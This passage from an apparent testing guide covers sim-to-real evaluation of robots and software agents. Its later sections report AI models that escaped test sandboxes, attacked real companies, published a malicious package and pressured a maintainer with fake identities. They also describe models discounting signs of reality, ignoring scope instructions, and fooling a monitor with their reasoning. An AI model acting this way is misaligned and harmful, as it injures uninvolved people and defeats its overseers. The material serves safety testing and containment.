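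The difference probably reflects how closely the test resembles the training data. A model trained on thousands of attempts at one task can predict the next attempt well, but its predictions are much less reliable for an object that was not in its training data. This seriously limits its use in safety tests, which concentrate on events that are rare in recordings. Ten million recordings of ordinary walks along the pavement may include very few collisions, so a world model trained on them could show the robot passing smoothly through a situation in which it would really hit someone.

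Even the successful model gave slightly higher scores than the physical trials. A small optimistic bias does little harm when developers compare programs, but in a safety test it causes testers to miss physical failures. Testers can measure the bias with paired runs, as they would for any other simulator, and should include runs in which the robot fails. If they check only successes, they will not learn whether the model can reproduce failures at all.

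## Dividing a test budget among the three environments

How testers should divide a budget depends on whether they want to find as many failures as possible or to estimate how often the system fails. Suppose they have simulated 20,000 encounters between the delivery robot and pedestrians, chosen at random from its operating conditions. In this invented example, the robot would fail 10% of the encounters physically. Misses make up 3% of all encounters and false alarms 2%:

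| | Would fail physically | Would pass physically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 1,400 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Passed in simulation | 600 (misses) | 17,600 | 18,200 |

The testers can run 200 physical tests. If they use all of them on encounters that failed in simulation, they will find about 156 failures, compared with about 20 if they choose encounters at random. But testing only encounters that failed in simulation can't reveal any of the 600 failures that the simulation missed, and the resulting failure rate of about 78% is useless as an estimate of the overall rate of 10%.

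### Screening for failures

*Screening* means using cheap tests to decide which conditions deserve expensive ones. For the delivery robot, it has three steps:

1. **Digital tests propose conditions.** Testers run the detector on altered pictures and note where it does badly, such as dark coats at dusk. They add conditions that a digital test can't assess, such as wet slopes, and a few that the detector passed, because most closed-loop failures in Haq and colleagues' study had no matching open-loop failure.
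2. **Simulation ranks them.** Testers simulate each condition many times and rank the conditions by how often the robot fails and how close it comes to the pedestrian. They also group the failures by cause.
3. **Physical tests confirm the worst and sample the passes.** Testers run one or two examples of each suspected cause, then some of the encounters that passed in simulation.

Only the last group can reveal a miss, but it is easy to cut when money is short because most of its tests will pass. With 100 physical tests, testers might spend 50 on simulated failures, 25 on passes that look doubtful and 25 on passes chosen at random. Testing the doubtful passes should find more misses per test, while the random sample gives a rough estimate of how common misses are. If none of the 25 random passes fails, up to 11% of simulated passes could still be misses, at the 95% confidence level.

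### Using the simulator's uncertainty to choose which passes to repeat

In the study of the small car and its digital twin, Stocco and colleagues also tried to identify doubtful passes. They ran the steering network 64 times on each simulated picture, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measured how much the steering angles varied. A large variation suggests that the network is uncertain. They proposed repeating a simulated pass on the real track only if its average uncertainty was above the median for that network.

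They had already run all the tests physically, so they could check what this rule would have missed:

| Simulated passes | Number | Failed physically |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty above the median (repeat) | 42 | 21 |
| Uncertainty below the median (skip) | 44 | 4 |
| Total | 86 | 25 |

The rule would have roughly halved the number of physical tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. Running 42 tests chosen at random would have found about 12 failures.

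The rule missed 4 of 25 failures, or 16%. Stocco and colleagues report 5%, but that figure is 4 out of all 86 tests. In all four missed failures, the car left the track and didn't get back, so the rule missed 19% of the 21 most serious failures. It also saved less time than the 13 or so hours they claim, since 44 tests at their average of five minutes each would take less than four hours.

The evidence comes from three networks, and one of them, DAVE-2, accounts for 16 of the 25 failures. The researchers also considered steering angle and lane position, but kept uncertainty because it was the only measure that worked on these data, so it may do less well on new tests. For the delivery robot, the detector's uncertainty could help testers find pedestrians the detector might overlook, but not worn brakes. Testers should therefore use uncertainty to decide which passes to repeat first, as Stocco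 and colleagues recommend, and still repeat a few with low uncertainty.

### Finding more failures doesn't always make a system safer

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) warns against judging a test programme by the number of faults it finds. It cites an old study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of such faults without making the software noticeably more reliable.

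They compare two ways of looking for a fault. Testers can choose encounters at random in proportion to how often they occur in use, or divide them into types and test every type. If a fault causes a failure in a share *q* of encounters, *t* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ᵗ. If testers divide the encounters into types, run *tᵢ* tests of type *i*, and each has a chance *dᵢ* of revealing the fault, they miss it with probability

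(1 − *d*₁)^*t*₁ × (1 − *d*₂)^*t*₂ × … , with one factor for each type.

Suppose a fault in the delivery robot causes a failure in one in 1,000 encounters, and testers can run 1,000 simulations. They can choose all 1,000 at random or run 100 of each of ten types.

| Where the fault occurs | Chance of missing it with random tests | Chance of missing it with 100 tests of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Only on wet slopes, 2% of encounters | 37% | 0.6% |
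| Only on ordinary straight pavement, 50% of encounters | 37% | 82% |

The robot fails in 5% of encounters on wet slopes, so 100 tests there are very likely to include a failure. On straight pavement it fails in only 0.2%, and testing every type equally takes most of the budget away from the one type where that fault occurs. Neither method is always better, so testers who don't know where the faults are should divide their simulations between the two.

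### Correcting a simulated failure rate with paired tests

To estimate how often the robot fails, testers could simply run 200 encounters physically and count the failures. But they can get a more precise answer from the same 200 tests by also simulating those encounters and using the differences to correct a much larger simulation. If *G* is 1 when the simulated robot fails and 0 when it passes, and *F* is the same for the physical robot, the corrected estimate is

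(average of *G* over *N* simulated encounters) + (average of *F* − *G* over *n* paired encounters).

In the example, 9% of the 20,000 simulated encounters fail. A typical set of 200 paired encounters would contain six misses and four false alarms, so the average difference is (6 − 4) ÷ 200, or +1 percentage point. Adding this to the 9% gives a corrected estimate of 10%. The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is, because the correction removes the simulator's bias as measured by the paired tests.

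A poor simulator does make the estimate less precise. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a paper on planning sample sizes, gives the variance as one term for each group of tests:

variance = Var(*G*)/*N* + Var(*F* − *G*)/*n*.

With a simulated failure rate of 9%, Var(*G*) = 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.082. The difference *F* − *G* is +1 for 3% of encounters, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.05 − 0.01² = 0.0499. The variance of the estimate is therefore

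0.082/20,000 + 0.0499/200 = 0.000254.

The standard error is the square root of this, or 1.6 percentage points. For 200 physical tests alone, it is the square root of 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200, or 2.1 points. Reaching 1.6 points without the simulator would take about 355 physical tests, so the simulator saves about 155 of them.

Nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the 200 pairs, so more simulation would hardly help. The result is as precise as one from 310 physical tests with 2,000 simulated encounters, 355 with 20,000, and 361 with an unlimited number. If a physical test costs 1,000 times as much as a simulated one, the same formula gives about 40 simulated encounters per physical test as the best use of the budget, or about 8,000 for 200 physical tests.

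### What to do when the simulator is often wrong

Now suppose that misses and false alarms each make up 6% of encounters. The simulated failure rate is exactly right, at 10%, but the simulator is often wrong about which encounters fail. The variance of *F* − *G* rises to 0.12 and the standard error to 2.5 points, so the testers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

They can avoid this by giving the simulation a weight, *λ*:

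(average of *F* over the pairs) + *λ* × [(average of *G* over the *N* encounters) − (average of *G* over the pairs)].

With *λ* = 1, this is the corrected estimate above. With *λ* = 0, it ignores the simulator. *PPI++* (2023) introduced this weight for *prediction-powered inference*, a general method for correcting many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. The older method of *control variates* leads to the same formula, and Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the best weight as

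*λ* = [*N*/(*N* + *n*)] × Cov(*F*, *G*)/Var(*G*).

For pass-or-fail results, the second fraction is how much a simulated failure raises the chance of a physical one. In the poor simulator, 40% of tests that fail in simulation would also fail physically, compared with 6.7% of those that pass. The difference is 0.33, and the best weight is also about 0.33.

| | Misses 3%, false alarms 2% | Misses 6%, false alarms 6% |
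|---|---|---|
| 200 physical tests alone | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| With simulation, *λ* = 1 | 1.6 points (worth 355 tests) | 2.5 points (worth 149 tests) |
| With simulation, best *λ* | 1.5 points (worth 400 tests) | 2.0 points (worth 225 tests) |

With the best weight, adding simulation results can't make the estimate less precise than one from physical tests alone. In practice, testers must estimate the weight from their own pairs, which can make the result look more precise than it is. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that in one common version of the method, the calculated variance is always below that of physical tests alone, even if the simulator is worthless. A simple precaution is to set the weight with an earlier batch of pairs and leave those pairs out of the estimate.

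The benefit of simulation depends on the correlation *ρ* between simulated and physical results. With unlimited simulation and the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction *ρ*². With a correlation of 0.9, each physical test is as informative as about five physical tests without simulation. With a correlation of 0.4, it is as informative as about 1.2. Sohail and colleagues' simulator would have a correlation of about 0.4 at the 5% failure rate considered earlier.

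### Results on cars and robots

Luo and colleagues tried the method on recorded drives by a real car at intersections. They used 138 drives, each with a matching simulation, and 781 further simulations to estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle. The estimate's variance was 83% lower than with physical data alone, so matching its precision without the simulator would have taken 807 drives.

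The correlation was above 0.9 because the conditions were unusually favourable. The simulator reconstructed each drive from a recording of it, and the same driving software controlled the car in the real drive and the simulation. The correlation was also for the average gap between cars, which doesn't indicate how often they collide. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover rare, extreme outcomes.

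Researchers measured how closely a four-legged robot followed commands to move at a given speed. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.07, and using the simulation reduced the variance of the performance estimate by only 0.3%. They then used some of the pairs of simulated and physical results to train a small model that predicted the physical result from the simulated one and the command, which reduced the variance by about 6%. They write that matching this without simulation would have taken 38% more physical tests. But variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is worth only about 6% more tests. The 38% figure leaves out the pairs they used to train the model.

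Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. In one experiment, they tested 60 objects both physically and in simulation, from five starting positions each, and simulated up to 700 more objects. Physical and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding the simulated results narrowed the confidence interval for the arm's average score by 14%, which reduced the number of physical trials needed by about a quarter. For a second control program, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about a fifth.

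When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position, the second program's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulation showed that one position was harder than the others, but it didn't predict which objects the arm would drop from the easier ones. They therefore recommend checking that *F* − *G* varies less than *F* before running a large simulation. They also found easy ways to raise the correlation, such as using the same random seed in both environments and averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions.

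The method requires the extra simulated cases to come from the same population as the physical ones, and their experiment doesn't fully meet this condition. The researchers took the 700 extra objects from a library of 3D models, which they filtered for objects resembling the real toys. If the library objects were easier to grasp than the toys, the estimate would be too high, and the paired tests would not correct it.

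The physical tests must also be a random sample. *Beyond Binary Success*, a paper on delicate tasks for robot arms, chooses its physical trials uniformly at random from the simulated ones. Testers can't substitute the worst cases from screening, because the average of *F* − *G* would then describe only those cases.

### Serving both aims with the same tests

Testers can use some of the same physical tests for both aims if they choose at random within groups. In the example, they would sample simulated failures and simulated passes separately, find the physical failure rate in each group, and weight it by the group's size:

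0.09 × 78% + 0.91 × 3.3% = 10%.

They can now test simulated failures more heavily than their 9% share without distorting the result. The most precise split for this example is 37 tests on simulated failures and 163 on simulated passes:

| How testers choose the 200 physical tests | Failures found | Misses among them | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from simulated failures | 156 | 0 | No valid estimate |
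| At random from all encounters | 20 | 6 | 1.6 points (*λ* = 1) |
| 37 from simulated failures, 163 from simulated passes | 34 | 5 | 1.4 points |

Even the best split for estimation puts four-fifths of the tests on encounters that passed in simulation. Simulated passes are usually right, but they outnumber simulated failures ten to one, so a small error in their estimated failure rate has a larger effect on the overall estimate. The best split depends on how often the simulator is wrong. Testers don't know this in advance, so they need a small first batch of tests to estimate it.

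More elaborate methods choose each test separately. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses an expensive measurement only where it is likely to be worth the cost. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides a budget among several measurements with different prices, one of which could come from a hardware-in-the-loop bench. Both papers are about grading AI model outputs, where measurements need no setup. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a program chooses the camera angle, table height and object position for each of 100 trials on a real robot arm. For most teams, choosing tests at random within a few groups is easier to carry out and explain.

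### When to stop testing

Many teams stop once they have covered a planned list of scenario types. Zhao and colleagues object that coverage doesn't show how much risk remains. They argue that the stopping rule should depend on the *residual risk*, the chance that the system fails in an encounter typical of its use, and on how much of it the people responsible will accept. If the encounters fall into types, the residual risk is

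*θ* = the sum over all types of *θᵢ* × *Opᵢ*,

where *θᵢ* is the failure rate for type *i* and *Opᵢ* is the share of encounters of that type. If the robot fails 5% of encounters on wet slopes, which make up 2% of the total, and 0.2% of the rest, wet slopes contribute 0.1 percentage points and everything else contributes about 0.2. Further work on wet slopes could therefore remove only about a third of the risk. The shares matter as much as the failure rates, and they change with the seasons or when the robot gets a new route.

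Testers can then stop when the whole confidence interval is above or below the acceptable rate. With an estimate of 10% and a standard error of 1.6 points, the 95% interval is about 7% to 13%. The robot passes if the acceptable rate is 15% and fails if it is 5%. If the acceptable rate is 12%, the testers need more physical tests.

Testers who want to stop early need a method that allows for repeated checks, as they do when comparing programs. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, treat estimation as a series of bets, and Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, extend this to intervals that remain valid whenever testers stop. Testers bet on each physical result at odds that would be fair if a proposed failure rate were correct. A gambler at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so testers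 can rule out any proposed rate if betting against it multiplies the stake that much. Chen and Weng demonstrate their version only on synthetic examples.

Even with these methods, a small number of physical tests is not enough to support a claim about rare failures. Suppose the robot fails in 0.1% of simulated encounters and 200 paired tests show no disagreement. The formula then gives a standard error of only 0.02 points. But by the 3/*n* rule, failures that the simulator misses could still make up 1.5% of encounters, so the robot could be failing about 16 times as often as estimated. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that if failures are rare, a small physical sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that never produces a failure will appear to match it. Such claims also need other evidence that the simulator can be trusted, such as measurements of the brakes and sensors.

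### Returning physical failures to the simulator

When the robot fails a physical test, testers should recreate the test in simulation with the measured light, speeds and delays. If the simulated robot also fails, they can vary the conditions to see which others cause the failure. If it passes, something in the simulator is wrong or missing. For example, if the simulator lacked glare, testers need to repeat the low-sun simulations that the robot passed once engineers have added it, because the robot may now fail some of them.

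False alarms also matter, since each one can waste a physical test, but they matter less than missed hazards. Zhao and colleagues describe false alarms as tolerable and missed hazards as catastrophic.

They also propose a check on whether a simulator is accurate enough and illustrate it with invented figures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want to be 95% confident that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%. Simulating 4,000 scenarios raises this to 91%. The testers then improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%), and just reach 95%.

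Passing this check is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that similar rates can hide different failures, as they did with the small car. Also, if engineers keep adjusting the simulator until it agrees with the same 500 road scenarios, it may not agree with the next 500. Testers should therefore set aside some physical results, or collect new ones, for the final comparison. Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating the check with data from the deployed system.

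### Repeating tests after an update

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues against presuming that evidence for one configuration is still valid after a material change, such as a change to the hardware, software, calibration or scope of the task. For the delivery robot, the kind of change determines where retesting starts. A retrained detector goes back through the stored pictures, the simulated encounters and a new set of paired physical tests. New tyres don't affect the stored pictures, but testers have to measure the stopping distance again and update the simulator before repeating its tests. Every fault the team has fixed should also stay in the test set, in case a later update brings it back.

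The old correction may not apply to the new detector. If the new detector does better in simulated glare but no better in real glare, misses become more common, and last month's average of *F* − *G* is too small. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) still makes some use of the old data. It trains a model on simulations and on records from earlier versions to predict how the current version will perform, then corrects the predictions with new physical tests of the current version, so errors in the old data can't bias the result. On driving and robot-arm tasks, this reduced the variance by up to 38%, about as much as running 60% more physical tests would.

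If the team only needs to know whether an update made the robot better, it can compare the two versions directly and stop once the difference is clear. *Beyond Binary Success* describes a method for comparing control programs this way that works with graded scores as well as passes and failures. On existing data from more than 4,500 physical trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% less testing than methods that fix the number of trials in advance.

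## Testing agents that act only through software

Suppose the company that runs the delivery robots also handles complaints with an agent, a language model connected to software tools. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order on the company's website and issues a refund through a payment service. This deployment is still a closed loop even though nothing in it is physical, and the agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

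The four questions about deployment still apply, but disturbances enter through emails, web pages and files, and the agent has accounts and permissions instead of lenses and brakes. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat the system under test as a combination of four parts: the model, the *harness* (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and limits), the environment, and the person or institution that gives the agent its authority. A change to any of these can change the result, so a score reflects the whole combination rather than the model alone.

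### Four environments for software agents

*Recorded tasks* consist of saved web pages and a record of what a person did on them. *Mind2Web* (2023), a well-known set, has more than 2,000 tasks from 137 websites. The agent chooses one action at a time, and a program compares each choice with the person's. The program marks the agent wrong for using the search box where the person used a menu, even if both lead to the right page. Because this is open-loop testing, it can't show whether the agent would recover from a wrong click.

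With *emulated tools*, a second language model imitates the services that the agent calls. For example, when the agent requests a refund, the second model writes a plausible reply. ToolEmu made this approach well known in 2023. Emulation lets testers try dangerous situations without building real software, but the emulator may accept a payment that the real service would refuse. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures ToolEmu found would also be failures in reality. That figure is based on their judgement, not on repeating the tests with real tools.

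A *sandboxed copy* is working software on the testers' own computers, filled with invented data and reset after each run. According to *WebForge* (2026), the benchmark WebArena has 812 tasks on four such web applications and uses programs to check the outcomes. In WebArena's first results, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks and people completed 78%. These figures are out of date, but many later benchmarks use the same design.

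*Live services* are the real websites and accounts, so a live test is the counterpart of a physical one.

| | What answers the agent | What the test leaves out | Effects that testers can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tasks | Nothing | Every consequence of the agent's actions | None |
| Emulated tools | Another language model | The services' real rules, errors and permissions | None |
| Sandboxed copy | Working software with invented data | Changing websites, other users, blocks on automated visitors, real accounts | None, if the isolation holds |
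| Live service | The real service | Rare events, and any permissions that testers withhold | Messages, payments, deleted data, harm to other users |

### Results on copied and live websites

The *Mind2Web* team expected systems trained on their saved pages to transfer readily to live websites. Two years later, in *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge the agents' results. Agents did far worse than in published results on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, and many recent agents did no better than a simple one from early 2024.

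WebVoyager also uses live sites, but only 15 of them, so this drop mainly shows how much a live result depends on the choice of sites and tasks and on who judges the outcome. It doesn't measure the difference between copies and live sites, because both results come from live sites.

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen. In the best of 22 evaluations in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the agent succeeded on 42% of tasks, while *BrowserForge* (2026) lists newer agents at 69% and 79%. The harness affects both score and cost. In the 2025 evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with one harness, at a cost of $1,577, and 36.7% with another, at $246.

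*WebChoreArena* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. Its 532 tedious tasks run on copied websites, and its developers also wrote 70 similar tasks for real ones:

| Where the tasks ran | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied websites | 48.3% | 36.8% | 3.4% |
| Real websites | 31.4% | 24.3% | 5.7% |

The models ranked in the same order in both environments, and the two better ones scored about a third lower on real websites. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but the real tasks were not copies of the simulated ones and may have been harder. The order of the top two on real websites depends on a difference of only five tasks, 22 successes against 17. A better comparison would copy the real sites and run the same tasks on both versions on the same day, as in the paired tests of robots.

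Live tests are also difficult to repeat. *WebForge* cites a finding that 12% of a sample of *Mind2Web* tasks stopped working within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that a changed page can make the stored answer wrong, and that many sites use puzzles to block automated visitors. The agent may face the same blocks in deployment, so testers should count them separately from the agent's own mistakes.

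Because live pages change, testers often use a language model to judge success. In one study that *WebForge* cites, GPT-4o agreed with people only 68% of the time. If a judge were wrong about 32% of successes and 32% of failures, an agent that succeeds at 30% of tasks would score 43%, and one that succeeds at 60% would score 54%. The measured difference between them would be 11 points instead of 30.

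*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends choosing the environment to suit the claim. Testers need matched conditions to compare two models, and these are easier to arrange in a copy of a website than on the live site. They can compare two complete agents on live sites if both get the same tasks, access, judge and budget.

A single attempt per task is rarely enough in either environment. Zhu and Cai cite a benchmark of customer-service tasks on which agents that sometimes succeeded were much less likely to succeed every time. If the refund agent handles a type of complaint correctly 80% of the time, it has a 17% chance of handling eight in a row correctly.

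### Tests that reached real systems

A live test can also harm uninvolved people. The clearest examples come from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a test network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests to find out what the model can do.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

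The instructions in these tests said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, had left the connection open. The three incidents went differently:

- In four runs, the test's invented company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data.
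- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it.
- In one run, an internal research model broke into a company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who read a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them too. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first large search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

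In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. It has since set requirements for outside partners and added monitors that halt a run if the agent probes the boundary or unexpectedly reaches the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate.

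The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

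Nine of the ten runs were among 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs were not independent trials, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Testers can't reset the internet between runs as they can a sandboxed copy.

The rules were also unclear. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks agents could attack and several they could not, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't regard this as a full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

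AISI learned of the problem through general security monitoring rather than monitoring of the test, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also introducing monitors that can block actions during a run, and checks to ensure that every task has a permitted solution.

### Moving the tests into simulation

In September, AISI published a test of the same kind of behaviour in which the agent could not reach any real person. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, other language models emulated every tool. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes scenarios that AISI wrote to resemble the earlier incident. Most began with a summary of earlier work, like those an agent receives when a long task no longer fits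 in its memory, because such summaries had played a part in the incident. Language models judged the results, and people checked their judgements.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated outside software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

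There are too few live runs to check these rates. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 live runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 15%. The two tests also count different things, since neither of the two unsanctioned actions in that run was a completed attack of this kind.

A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), tested several models in simulation. Most sometimes took unsanctioned actions, and Mythos 5 did so most often, as it had on the live internet. The match between simulated and live results is encouraging, but the simulation's builders already knew what had happened live. They showed that a simulation can reproduce a known failure, which is easier than predicting a new one. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not anticipate its incidents, although they now cover them.

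Anthropic's simulation included an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only 21% of AISI's live runs. Like a guided search, a test designed to provoke failures can't measure how often they occur in use.

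Anthropic also built a simplified version of the OpenAI incident. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a positive control, a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, did so in 38% of runs. Without that control, nobody could have told whether the other models had behaved well or the attack was impossible in the simulation.

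AISI's newest published test of hacking ability, from December 2026, uses a sandboxed copy of a well-defended company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the test without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished.

The network had no human defenders, real users or cloud-based login services, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. But the runs covered only one network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any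 well-defended organisation.

### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a pedestrian detector, an agent might change its behaviour because it is being tested. If it recognises a test and becomes more careful, the test will miss failures. An agent that believes nothing is real may instead do things that it would avoid in deployment. This produces false alarms in a simulation, and real damage if the agent is mistaken about being in one.

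OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, measured how often a model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested. In one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. A single run can't show that training usually has this effect. The figure also covers only what the model wrote, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a test without changing its behaviour.

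Later work supports both possibilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's statements about being tested have little effect on its behaviour. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then made it behave during the test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. This shows that recognition can affect behaviour, at least in a model trained to react to it. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

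To see how realistic a test looks to a model, testers can show the model two transcripts and ask which is more likely to come from a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes this method and uses transcripts from deployment for comparison. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) objects that asking a model whether something is a test doesn't reveal whether the model noticed that it was being tested while doing the original task.

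Changing the evidence in front of the agent is a more direct approach. Anthropic restarted Claude Opus 4.7 from points in the incident transcript, with and without an added clue, and measured how often it acted against the real company:

| Clue added to the transcript | Acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
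| A note in the instructions that access was prohibited | 0% |

More realism made almost no difference to how this model behaved, as it had already identified the company as real. Its behaviour depended on whether it had permission.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is harder to interpret, and it is unclear whether a more convincing simulation would have stopped the model from taking harmful actions. In Anthropic's simulated runs, it took severely harmful actions only when its written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. But when Anthropic edited the transcript of the real incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often and still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief may therefore have been partly an excuse, in which case a more realistic test would affect its written reasoning more than its actions.

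These experiments cover a few situations in which the agent had already been told to attack something, so they are weak evidence about an agent that handles refunds. Testers could give the refund agent the same complaints in two versions, one with obviously invented customer names and one based on real emails, and compare its actions. If its actions differ, the version closer to real use is the better guide. The agent may also act the same way in both because it recognised both as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside findings on evaluation awareness.

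### Containing a realistic test

The incidents suggest some checks before any test of an agent that can act on the outside world:

1. Block outgoing connections by default, then try to connect from inside the environment to confirm that the block works. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open.
2. Make sure that no invented company, address or software package shares its name with a real one.
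3. State which systems the agent may act on. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions would probably have kept its models off the internet, but Astra sometimes ignored such instructions in simulation, so they can't replace isolation.
4. Confirm that the task has a permitted solution, unless the purpose is to see what the agent does without one.
5. Watch the agent's actions during the run, with the power to stop it.

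The monitor shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its actions. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

Testers can first try unusual complaints on the refund agent using emulated tools, then run it on a sandboxed copy of the order and payment systems to check whether the right customer gets the right amount. Next, they can run it silently, as with the mammogram tool, so that the agent reads real complaints and drafts refunds but a person makes every decision. If it drafts 300 refunds without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/*n* rule. Its first live account should therefore have a low refund limit and no permission to delete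 anything.

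## What regulators and standards ask for, and how to judge a test report

The delivery company can decide for itself when its refund agent is ready for a live account. In the European Union, the maker of a driverless car has to convince an approval authority, and the law limits how much of the evidence can come from simulation. The rules for automated driving are unusually detailed, and most of what they require would also improve a test report on a delivery robot.

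### The United Nations rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They follow a "multi-pillar" approach, which combines five sources of evidence:

- **Audit.** Assessors examine how the manufacturer manages safety over the vehicle's whole life. They also examine its *safety case*, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence.
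- **Virtual tests.** Simulation can cover many situations, including some that are too dangerous to stage.
- **Track tests.** A real vehicle meets dummies and other stand-ins on a closed site.
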